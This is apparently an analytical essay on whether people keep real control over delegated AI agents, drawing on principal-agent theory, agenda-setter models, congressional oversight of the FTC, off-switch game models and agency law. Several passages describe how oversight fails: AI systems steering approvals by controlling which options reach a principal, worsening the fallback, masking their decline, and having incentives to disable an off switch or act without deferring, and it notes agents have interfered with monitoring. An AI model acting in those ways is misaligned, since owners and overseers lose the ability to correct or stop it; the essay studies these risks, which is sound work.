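In practice, E depends on how much work agents do and how long a person needs to check it. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, meaning that they completed tasks of that length half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is growing roughly tenfold a year.

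If checking a piece of work took a tenth as long as doing it, a manager with 40 hours a week could check about fifteen 27-hour tasks. If the tasks became ten times as long, she could check only one or two. She couldn't safely approve the rest unread, because a model fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its time horizon.

Agents at work may be doing much shorter tasks than this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If agents hand back their work in such short pieces, the people in charge have many more chances to look at it.

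Checking also need not take longer as the work grows. In September 2026, the developer Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, adds that one researcher directed dozens of agents. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need 150 days to read the proof, but a computer can check it instead.

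The researcher therefore knew very little about the individual steps. This hardly mattered, because the agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Such a proof is hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense. People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they meant, but its statement is short.

Martin also describes a later experiment in which a thousand agents, one leading the rest, reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. People chose the 60 statements to prove and made the job easier by supplying definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The agents worked out the rest, including how to divide the labour. Each had its own closed computing environment without internet access. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories)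 checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another program separately reviewed the team's actions. The experiment involved far more agents than in September and much less human direction. People kept control of the goal and the limits but left the checking to software.

A program can check few of the shipowner's decisions. It can't verify, for example, that a rate below cost will win a merchant's grain traffic in the autumn. Newsroom America reports that developers find it harder to apply reinforcement learning (training by reward) where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. So the owner depends most on her own knowledge in the decisions where an agent's judgment is weakest. When agents deal with one another, she may have even less time to use that knowledge. *Patterns and problems in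 emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and predicts that agents alone will run some institutions.

### What an override rate can show

A firm might try to measure its staff's real authority by counting how often they overrule the system. Aghion and Tirole suggest such a count for human organisations, but they warn that it needs correcting, because a subordinate may not propose his favourite project if he knows it will be rejected.

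The count is also ambiguous without any such self-censorship. If α is the probability that the owner and the system prefer the same project, the share of the system's proposals that she overrules is

E(1 − α).

An owner who knows the facts 10% of the time, and whose AI system proposes what she would want 80% of the time, overrules 2% of its proposals. An owner who always knows the facts, and whose system proposes what she would want 98% of the time, also overrules 2%. But 18% of the first owner's decisions are approvals of proposals she would have rejected had she known the facts, while the second owner makes no such approvals.

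People's habits also affect how often they override the system. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, cites experiments in which people relied too much on algorithms, relied on them too little after seeing them make mistakes, or used the same advice differently depending on how it was presented. A firm could therefore raise its override rate by showing staff a few of the system's errors, without teaching them anything about the proposals they review.

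A more informative test would be to insert some proposals that the staff would certainly reject if they understood them, and count how many they catch. This gives an estimate of E that doesn't depend on how good the system normally is. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whom people court, since they will court whoever has real authority. If the timber merchants of Riga start wording their letters to suit the pricing system and stop inviting the owner to dinner, she has probably lost some of her real authority.

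### Power over the options

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner who knows the facts can choose any project. In practice, the person who approves a project may see only one proposal, which she must accept or reject. Whoever decides which options reach her has agenda control. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analysed this power in local referendums on public spending. An official proposes a budget, and if the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official wants the largest budget that will pass. They noted that his motive may be sincere, as when a school superintendent believes that more schooling is good for the town.

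The same logic applies to a single principal. Suppose the shipowner has no ships in the grain trade and would like four, while her system pursues growth and has a target of ten. She dislikes having too many ships as much as having too few, so she will accept any number up to eight, which is as far from four as zero is. The system can therefore propose eight. She is indifferent between eight ships and none, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that someone who is indifferent says yes.

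She knew exactly what she was approving, and her veto was real. Yet eight ships are no better for her than none, and the system has taken the whole gain from the deal. In this example,

largest acceptable proposal = 2 × her ideal − the status quo,

as long as the status quo is below her ideal. If she already had three ships in the trade, the system could get her to accept only five.

The proposer can therefore get more when refusing is more unpleasant. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote then no longer means having no public service at all. A firm that keeps a competent chartering department has a similar protection, because it can refuse the system's plan and still send its ships somewhere useful. If the firm has dismissed everyone who could do that work, refusing means idle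 ships, and the owner will accept much worse plans.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer can't change the fallback. A system that runs the firm's contracts might be able to change it, for example by letting a charter lapse before asking for approval of its replacement. This could leave the owner with a worse choice even if the system didn't intend it.

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a proposer who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to what the earlier votes have left in place. Under a condition that holds in many settings, such as dividing up a budget, the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters look ahead. This result applies to voting bodies, not to the lone shipowner, who can always refuse ten ships. A board of directors who want different things may be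 easier to lead to ten ships step by step.

These models depend heavily on their assumptions. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Two assumptions need rethinking when an AI system draws up the options. Romer and Rosenthal's official has a monopoly on proposals, whereas the owner can easily ask a second system for a plan. If one system proposes eight ships and another five, she takes five, and real competition for her approval would bring the offer down to four. However, the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model know what each proposal would mean for them, and an owner without that knowledge may not realise that four was possible.

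A second system also helps less if it leaves out the same options as the first. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. Park also considers the supplier, whose training of the system limits what it will recommend. A deploying firm can change its instructions and procedures but can't retrain a model it accesses through the supplier's servers. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the firm delegates to a system whose limits the supplier has set.

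Park tested this with OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, from before and after alignment training. In this training, a developer adjusts a model towards chosen values such as honesty and safety. The models faced 20 business decisions with two options each, and Park varied the context to see whether legitimate reasons would change their recommendations. The trained Llama was much less able to adapt its recommendations than the untrained one, and the commercial models were at least about as rigid. Training also changed which stakeholders the models put first when asked to rank them.

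To express how hard a recommendation is to reverse, Park uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If a model recommends an option with probability p when the context is neutral, making it indifferent between the two options requires a shift of

½ ln(½ ÷ p) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − p)).

This is 0.51 when p is 0.9, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. If the supplier's training allows only a shift of 1, the firm may be able to reverse a recommendation the model makes nine times in ten, but not one it makes 99 times in a hundred. Nobody outside the supplier can observe this allowance directly, so the formula describes rigidity but doesn't explain it. Some rigidity is desirable, but Park points out that the limits that stop a system from recommending something dangerous also rule out some legitimate recommendations.

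This kind of agenda control can occur even when the proposer has no preferred outcome. An agent may leave out an option simply because the developer trained the model with other customers in mind, and the owner may never learn that the option existed.

Dixon proposes that firms carry out a weighted average of the system's recommendation and that of an independent, tested procedure, rather than approve or refuse the system's recommendation. Firms would raise the system's weight as evidence of its reliability builds up. If the tested procedure recommends three ships, the system recommends eight and each has half the weight, the owner buys five or six. The system can then no longer make the owner a take-it-or-leave-it offer. But a system with access to its weight could still get the owner to buy eight by recommending thirteen. The method also works only for decisions that a firm can average,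 which rules out yes-or-no decisions such as whether to sign a contract.

### Whether approving is deciding

An owner who signs whatever her system proposes is arguably still making a decision, just as a patient who follows her doctor's advice still decides to take the medicine. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this up to a point. The uninformed owner signs because she expects to do better by signing than by refusing, and she would stop if she came to expect losses. She has decided whom to trust, and her choice may be an excellent one.

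However, what the firm does also depends on thousands of smaller decisions. Changing one party's preferences while keeping the other's fixed shows who settles them. When E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, if only the owner starts to prefer grain to timber, the change affects just the 10% of decisions that she settles. If only the system starts to prefer grain, the change can affect 81% of decisions, and she will still sign them as long as she expects to gain on average.

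A system that tracks her reasons would propose grain once she told it about her new preference, and its 81% of the decisions would then come out as she wanted. But her signatures are not evidence that she has such a system, because she would have signed the other proposals as well.

The decisions she does examine can provide that evidence. Suppose she picks 100 of 1,000 proposals at random, investigates them properly and finds that she would have made the same choice every time. She can then be about 95% confident that she would disagree with no more than about 3% of the system's proposals. So she may have good grounds for approving the rest after examining a tenth of them, provided the system cannot tell which ones she will examine. The sample still gives her little protection if the few proposals she would have rejected include one that would ruin the firm.

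An owner may clearly decide to approve a proposal and still have little control over the outcome. The owner who accepted eight ships understood the proposal, was free to refuse it and would have refused nine, but she got eight because nobody offered her four.

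## The power to intervene, stop and dismiss

The owner who ended up with eight ships at least had to sign for them. Suppose she now stops approving contracts and keeps only the right to cancel them, change the system's instructions or switch it off. If she does none of these things for a year, she may have been in control throughout and had no reason to act, or she may have lost control partway through without noticing.

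Political scientists have had the same argument about the United States Congress, which delegates much of its work to regulatory agencies and then seems to ignore them. Congress rarely holds hearings about the agencies and looks only briefly at their budgets and senior appointments, and its members often know little about what the agencies do. Many scholars concluded that Congress did not control the agencies. Weingast and Moran (1983) tested this view against the opposing view, that Congress controls what the agencies decide, in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*

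### An agency that nobody corrects

Weingast and Moran point out in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that both theories predict few hearings. Congress can reward an agency through its budget, influence who runs it, and have congressional staff monitor it informally. Hearings and investigations are a "club behind the door" for agencies that get out of hand, and the more effective that threat is, the less often Congress has to carry it out.

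Suppose an agency would gain 5 from a policy that its committee in Congress dislikes, and would lose 50 if the committee found out and held hearings. If the committee finds out one time in five, the agency expects to lose 10 by defying it, so it obeys and there are no hearings. If the committee finds out one time in twenty, the agency expects to lose only 2.5, so it defies the committee, and in nineteen cases out of twenty there are still no hearings. Someone counting hearings would see almost no difference between the two situations, although the committee gets its way in the first and hardly ever in the second.

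The difference is in how the agency responds when the committee's wishes change. Weingast and Moran looked for this response at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In the late 1970s many people thought it was the typical runaway agency. It had tried to curb advertising aimed at children, sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, and investigated undertakers and used-car dealers. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the most controversial projects and cut back the agency's powers.

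Weingast and Moran measured what senators wanted using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC had higher ratings, the agency brought more of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a new consumer law, and fewer under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. Most of the rules that critics attacked in 1979 had also started in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 members were criticizing the FTC for being too slow.

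The principal changed after the 1976 election, when the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC carried on as before. It had many cases under way, and its new chairman had been chief of staff of its parent committee in the Senate. Weingast and Moran therefore read the 1979 hearings as a new subcommittee reversing its predecessor's policy, rather than as evidence that the agency had been defying Congress for years.

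This history is a little awkward for their argument. While the senators and the FTC wanted the same things, Congress did not need to use sanctions. Once they disagreed, the agency continued for about two years to do what the departed senators had wanted, and Congress had to use sanctions to intervene.

Terry Moe, another political scientist, criticized the study in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on his article, he thought it exaggerated the role of Congress by ignoring the president. For years the FTC had mainly provided jobs for politicians' supporters. After a critical report, President Nixon appointed two chairmen in succession who dismissed these supporters and turned the FTC into an active defender of consumers. Many members of Congress were reluctant to lose the jobs. So the subcommittee's ratings and the FTC's caseload may have moved together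 because the same public mood affected both the senators and the president.

Moe also doubted that Congress had much power to punish agencies. If an agency enforces a law too little, cutting its budget will make it enforce the law even less. New legislation is hard to pass, and the president chooses the people who run the agencies. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they have little reason to correct an agency that voters aren't thinking about. He complained more generally that the theory assumes control and then shows how it might work, without proving that anyone should expect it.

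He also asked whose wishes an agency must follow to count as controlled by Congress. Weingast and Moran partly shared this worry, since they concluded that agencies follow their committees closely but that the committees may not represent Congress. A firm can have the same problem. If a pricing system responds at once to the chartering manager but never to the owner, the owner does not control it, even though the manager does.

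Moe's objections weaken the claim that Congress dominated the FTC, but they don't justify the older inference that an agency must be independent because Congress leaves it alone.

### Alarms, patrols and abdication

A principal who does not watch her agent can still hear about what it does. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to find trouble and report it. As Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, these means include access to information and the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court. Members of Congress prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the watching and the complaints concern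 things that voters care about. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are highly accountable to Congress even though it seldom examines them directly.

The shipowner has alarms of this kind too. A customer whom the system overcharges will call her, and a port that it hasn't paid will hold the ship. But an alarm depends on someone who is worse off, knows it and can reach her. The timber merchant in Riga will not complain about a rate below cost. If ten thousand sensible contracts leave the firm dependent on one customer, nobody outside the firm has any reason to warn her.

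The agent may also have some influence over the alarm. Magazinnik contrasts McCubbins and Schwartz with Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies adapt to the procedures their principals impose and can often move first. Potter's example is free contraception in the United States, which a government department settled by issuing a rule, although people attribute it to President Obama's earlier healthcare law, which had left the matter open. If the owner's system also answers the firm's complaints, it controls which of them she hears about.

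In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), Kiewiet and McCubbins argued that the success of delegation depends on how well a principal delegates, not on how much. They rejected the older view that legislators who delegate always end up abdicating completely, usually by degrees. On their view, an owner can hand over all her pricing without abdicating if she has arranged to hear about trouble and kept the means to correct it, but she abdicates control of even a single shipping route if she hands it over without any such arrangements.

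According to Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, scholars who equated delegation with abdication assumed that expert officials would use their knowledge to mislead legislators, while their opponents assumed that oversight was enough to deal with the problem. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, later examined more than 14,000 infractions by agencies and found that those on which Congress held hearings were 18.5% less likely to recur. This suggests that hearings have a modest effect, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the possibility of a hearing changes how agencies behave.

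An unused threat is a less reliable restraint on AI agents than on an agency's officials. The officials can worry about next year's budget, while the shipowner's system acts on dispositions it acquired in training. Malenfant's models differed widely in how they responded to the prospect of a loss, so a threat that restrains one system may not restrain another. If the threat fails, the owner has to be able to correct the system after it has started to go wrong.

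### What unexercised control requires

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls control without interference "virtual" control. For example, a rider who knows that her horse will find its own way home may let the reins hang loose. She would pull the horse back if it turned towards the river, so she will get home whatever it is inclined to do. Someone on the same horse without reins might also get home, but only because the horse happened to go there.

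In Pettit's theory of political freedom, too, a person can hold power without using it. A slave with a kind or inattentive master may go years without an order, but he is still not free, because he can do as he likes only as long as the master lets him.

To see what would count as reins for the shipowner, suppose that her system starts doing something she would object to. For her objection to make a difference, she would have to notice what was happening, judge correctly that it was against her wishes, and act before it was final. The system would then have to obey her. If any one of these conditions fails, the system's action stands. Therefore

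chance of stopping it = chance she notices × chance she judges rightly × chance she acts in time × chance it obeys,

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each is 0.9, she stops only about 66% of the actions she would object to. If she notices just one bad contract in ten, she can't stop more than 10% of them, however good her judgment and however obedient the system.

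Moe's point about re-election suggests a further condition, that she would bother to step in. If stepping in costs her 3, she will let the system do anything that costs her less than 3. In a sense she has accepted these losses, so they do not show that she has lost control. But the system can still depart from her wishes within that limit, and over ten thousand contracts she could lose almost 30,000.

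Problems are likely to be harder to notice when an AI agent works well. Baum and colleagues draw on research about people who supervise automated machinery, whose attention drifts and who get used to anomalies. They recommend that an agent's owner decide in advance when it must stop and ask her, and that she later inspect its records and the reasons it gave. She then doesn't have to watch it all day. But the agent will stop only for the kinds of trouble that somebody anticipated, and she may discover the rest only when she reads the records.

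Staff who correct the system's mistakes can also hide its decline from the owner. Azevedo (2026) calls this problem masking in *Minimal Oversight*. Suppose the system gets two-thirds of its quotations right, and the staff catch and correct 70% of the errors. Customers then receive a correct quotation 90% of the time. If the system gets worse until only half of its quotations are right, customers still receive a correct one 85% of the time. An owner who judges the system by what customers receive may conclude that it hardly needs the staff.

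Azevedo's remedy is to judge the system by its work before anyone corrects it. He also shows that if a system is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in whatever they check, they must check at least 85% of its work for the final output to be right 80% of the time.

An owner may also notice everything and still misjudge it, as when she rubber-stamps proposals she would reject if she knew the facts.

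Intervening in time is hardest when the harm lies in a pattern of actions. Suppose the system signs 50 contracts an hour, and nobody could recognise the pattern from fewer than 200. Even an owner who watches constantly will find out only after four hours, when all 200 are already binding. The senators who joined the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC in 1977 had a slower version of this problem, because the agency was already working on many cases that their predecessors had encouraged.

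### Whether the system would let her stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of whether a machine would obey a human. A robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

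Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it waits, and she always knows whether the action is good, she allows it when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10. Waiting is then worth 6. But suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability ε in either case. Waiting is then worth

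0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

The robot therefore gains by waiting only if ε is below 0.4.

If the human never makes mistakes, the robot can't do worse by waiting for her decision. She will stop it only if the action is bad for her, and in that case stopping also serves the robot's objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that treats the human's decision as a random event. That robot learns nothing from being switched off, so it never does better by waiting than by choosing for itself.

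The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of doing harm if it acts at once. If the possible gain and loss are the same size and the action is more likely to be good than bad, the robot gains by waiting only when the human's chance of making a mistake is lower than the action's chance of being bad. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. A system that reasons this way will defer less as it gets better at working out what its owner wants, unless the owner's judgment improves too.

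The robot has more reason to wait for a person's decision when the potential losses are large. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, the robot gains by waiting as long as the person is wrong less than about 9% of the time. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch.

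*The Off-Switch Game* advises designers to represent a machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. It also finds that making a robot more willing to wait reduces its usefulness more sharply when it has more options to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

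In all these cases, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. If it instead gained 10 whenever it acted, whatever the action was worth to her, it would gain more by acting at once than by waiting for her decision, even if her judgment were perfect. Acting at once would gain it 10, while waiting would gain it an average of 6 because she would stop it four times in ten. The game therefore shows why a system with the right goal might obey, but it is not evidence that an owner's own system has that goal.

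The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

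| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the best the person can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so she is better off on average when the assistant sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational.

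If either the person or the assistant could tell the other everything, the one who then knew everything could safely decide alone. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can lead even an assistant that serves her perfectly to defer to her less often. A principal may therefore have to choose between better results and a veto over each action. An owner who cares only about profit might give up the veto, and she would then have less control over individual actions even though nothing had gone wrong.

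Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limit of their model: the robot can learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch. A robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, does not rely on built-in uncertainty. The AI system learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, so its deference depends on how the developer set those rewards.

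In all these models, the switch works only because the robot lets it work. Pettit would not consider this enough. In his theory, a powerful person's good will does not make the people under that power free. They need external checks that remove the powerful person's option of interfering with them. By that standard, if a system could ignore its owner but chooses not to, she is in much the same position as the slave with the kind master.

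The standard may be too strict, since an eighteenth-century captain could also have ignored letters from the ship's owner. Still, a technician who can cut the power at the data centre protects an owner better than the system's willingness to stop, provided he follows her orders and the system can't prevent him. AI agents have already interfered with human monitoring, so an owner should not assume that they will obey.

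### Managing without the agent

An owner can undo an act of her AI system by cancelling the charter it signed yesterday, and she can end its mandate by withdrawing its authority to sign any more. But even a working off switch may give her little power if her firm cannot keep trading without the system.

If contracts bind on signature, a shipowner who dismisses her AI system must still honour everything it has already signed. If she has agreed with the supplier to use the system for ten years, she may be able to cancel any charter she dislikes but not get rid of the system that signs them. The law also makes some grants of authority irrevocable. And if nobody else at the firm knows how to price a cargo, she can dismiss the system immediately, but her ships will then stay in port.

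The right to dismiss is useful mainly as a threat and, like her right to refuse the system's plans, it is only as good as her alternative. Suppose the system earns the firm 100 a year, a chartering department would earn 90, and changing over would cost the equivalent of 5 a year. She will dismiss the system if it earns less than 85, because

lowest result she will accept = what the firm would earn without the system − cost of changing over.

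Now suppose she closed the chartering department three years ago. The former staff have found other work, new staff would earn only 60 while they learned the trade, and moving the firm's records out of the supplier's software would raise the switching cost to 20. She will now keep the system as long as it earns more than 40. Her legal right to dismiss it has not changed, but its earnings can fall by 60 before she would gain by dismissing it, compared with 15 when she had the department.

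The owner can lose from this even if the system doesn't exploit it. The supplier can raise the price, or the system can get worse as markets change, and she will put up with either for longer than she once would have.

Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. The firm can do without the system only if

time to replace it < time the firm can survive without it.

If hiring and training a department to replace the AI system takes nine months and the firm would run out of cash in three, dismissing the system would ruin the firm's owner. She would do it only if keeping the system would ruin her sooner. A rival supplier could help a great deal by replacing the system in a few weeks, provided its software could use the firm's records.

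An owner may get into this position because the system has done well. If it had performed badly in its first year, she would have kept the chartering department. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe a similar risk for states, which they call "failure by success". A government introduces AI to save money and then loses the officials who knew how to do the work. The loss of their expertise and the money already spent on the new system make it harder to go back. Wuttke and colleagues connect this to a dilemma found in other kinds of delegation. Principals look for capable agents, but they find it hard to monitor or overrule an agent whose expertise far exceeds their own.

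Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom to find out how the public would react. They analysed answers from 1,198 members of an online panel. Each participant read three descriptions of government work in random order, covering tax returns, welfare applications and risk assessment in bail decisions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of each description.

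One version described how officials do the work now. Another described an AI system that did it faster and more cheaply. The other three described the same benefits but each added a different problem: the state had become dependent on the system, citizens had no effective way to challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them. In the tax version about dependence, the authority had laid off many of its human auditors. When the system made systematic errors on self-employed people's tax returns, the remaining staff lacked the expertise to find the cause, and the authority could hardly go back to human auditing.

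Participants then rated their agreement with two statements about control, including "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". On a scale from 1 to 7, the average sense of lost control was 4.14 when officials did the work and 5.43 when the state had become dependent on AI. The share above the midpoint rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. The effects were similar when citizens couldn't challenge the decisions (5.36) or nobody could understand them (5.43). All three problems also reduced trust in government, and 65.6% to 70.5% of participants who read about them wanted the state to use less AI.

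These effects are large, but the wording probably accounts for some of them. The tax version about dependence stated that the authority was at the mercy of its AI system, so participants who reported a loss of control may only have been agreeing with what they had just read. Wuttke and colleagues also had no version in which the state had become equally dependent on, say, a private contractor, so it is hard to know how much participants were reacting to AI and how much to dependence. They acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the participants were not a random sample of the population.

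The version that described only the benefits of AI is more revealing because it did not mention any loss of control. Compared with the version about officials, it raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. Participants apparently distinguished between a government that works well and one they control. However, their answers measure how much control they felt they had, and few of those who felt more in control when officials handled bail could have influenced a bail decision.

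## How the law defines a principal's control and attributes an agent's acts

If the shipowner tries to get out of a contract that her system signed, the judge will ask whether the system's signature counts as hers, not how much control she felt she had. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating an agent's act as the act of its principal. The owner may lose the case even if she could not have stopped the system.

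Most American rules on attribution come from court decisions. Judges often follow a summary of these rules, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, although it is not a statute.

### A right to instruct and dismiss

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people agree that one of them, the agent, will "act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The agent then owes the principal loyalty and must obey her lawful instructions.

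Control in this definition means the right to control the agent, even if the principal never uses it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes an official comment that the principal must keep the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions, and end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. A shipowner who sent her captain no letters for a year would still be his principal, because she could have written at any time.

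The Restatement's drafters did not expect this control to be complete because, as Kolt quotes them, "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". A captain who misreads a letter or picks a poor route is still the owner's agent.

An agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells his assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss had set a deadline and no budget. The boss therefore has to cover the $150, even if he would have chosen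 the postal service.

### Contracts the principal did not want

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's act can bind a principal even if she used her right of control to forbid it beforehand. Suppose the owner has told the merchants of Riga that a certain broker acts for her. On Monday she writes to the broker that he may no longer book grain. He reads the letter but books grain on Tuesday anyway, with a merchant who doesn't know about the change. The broker had no actual authority, but the contract still binds the owner because what she told the merchant led him to reasonably believe that the broker could act for her.

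Dismissing the broker would not have been enough either. The American Law Institute states that apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and ends only when the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. To stop the broker from binding her, the owner has to notify the merchants as well as the broker. She may also be liable for the acts of someone she never appointed, if she carelessly let people believe that he acted for her and they relied on that belief.

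Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains such rules by the premise that a principal who chooses to do business through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. Desai and Riedl explain that without such rules, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, so nobody could safely deal with an agent. This is a good reason to bind the principal, and it applies whether or not she could have prevented the contract.

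A principal can also adopt an act after it happens, which lawyers call ratification. If the broker had neither actual nor apparent authority to book the grain, the owner could still accept the contract, and the law would then treat it as if she had authorised it from the start. Taking the freight money may count as acceptance. She must know the important facts or knowingly accept without them, and she can't accept only part of the contract. An act can therefore become hers even though she had no control over it when it happened.

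Desai and Riedl mention a similar case involving software, in which the head of a company used AI tools to run his website, advertising and customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them. Unlike the owner in the grain case, he seems to have made that decision himself, though customers already had their quotations.

### Employees and other agents

Different rules apply when an agent injures someone. An employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job. For this purpose, the American Law Institute counts an agent as an employee if the principal decides the "manner and means" by which he works, or has the right to decide them. The captain is the shipowner's employee if she may tell him what speed to keep and when to post a lookout, but the Riga broker is not an employee because he decides for himself whom to call and when.

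In *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC*, an Oregon court drew the same distinction, saying that a principal directs an employee's methods as well as the result. Federal courts in the western United States use a broader formula. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.4 Agent and Principal*, defines every agent partly by the principal's control over "manner and means", or the right to that control. By that definition, the broker might not be an agent, although he signs contracts in the owner's name.

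Under either formula, a right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. The Arizona case *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* concerned a worker whose employer had lent him to another firm. The court explained that judges in such cases usually ask whether the original employer exercised actual control over the acts that caused the injury or kept a right to control them. A shipowner who has the right to instruct her captain on steering but never does is therefore as liable for a collision as one who directs him at the wheel.

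The law makes an exception when an employee goes off on business of his own. If the captain uses the ship to smuggle his own brandy and hits a pier, the owner may not be liable, because the captain didn't intend the trip to serve her. This exception depends on the captain's intent, so it is hard to apply to a machine.

### Powers that a principal cannot take back

An owner can normally revoke an agent's authority even if she has promised not to. She may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the authority ends once the agent knows she has revoked it.

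Suppose a bank lends a shipowner the price of her ship, and in return she gives the bank the power to sell the ship in her name if she stops paying. The American Law Institute calls this a power given as security. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, she can't revoke it, and it survives even if she becomes legally incapable of managing her affairs. It ends when she repays the loan. A shareholder can similarly give someone an irrevocable right to vote her shares, if legislation allows it.

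The bank's power to sell the ship has the same form as an agent's authority, but the American Law Institute distinguishes the two because the bank holds its power for its own benefit. A sale by the bank binds the owner even though she does not control it in the legal sense.

An AI system that did not respond to its off switch would resemble the bank, because revoking its authority would have no practical effect. But the owner knowingly gave the bank its power and got a ship in return, whereas she would have lost control of the AI system without agreeing to it.

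### Armed groups and the states behind them

Governments also act through others, and international courts have disagreed about how much control makes the others' acts their own.

In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which decided the case in 1986. The Court found that the United States had financed, trained, supplied and equipped the contras. Nicaragua also wanted the Court to attribute the contras' own acts, including the killing and kidnapping of civilians, to the United States.

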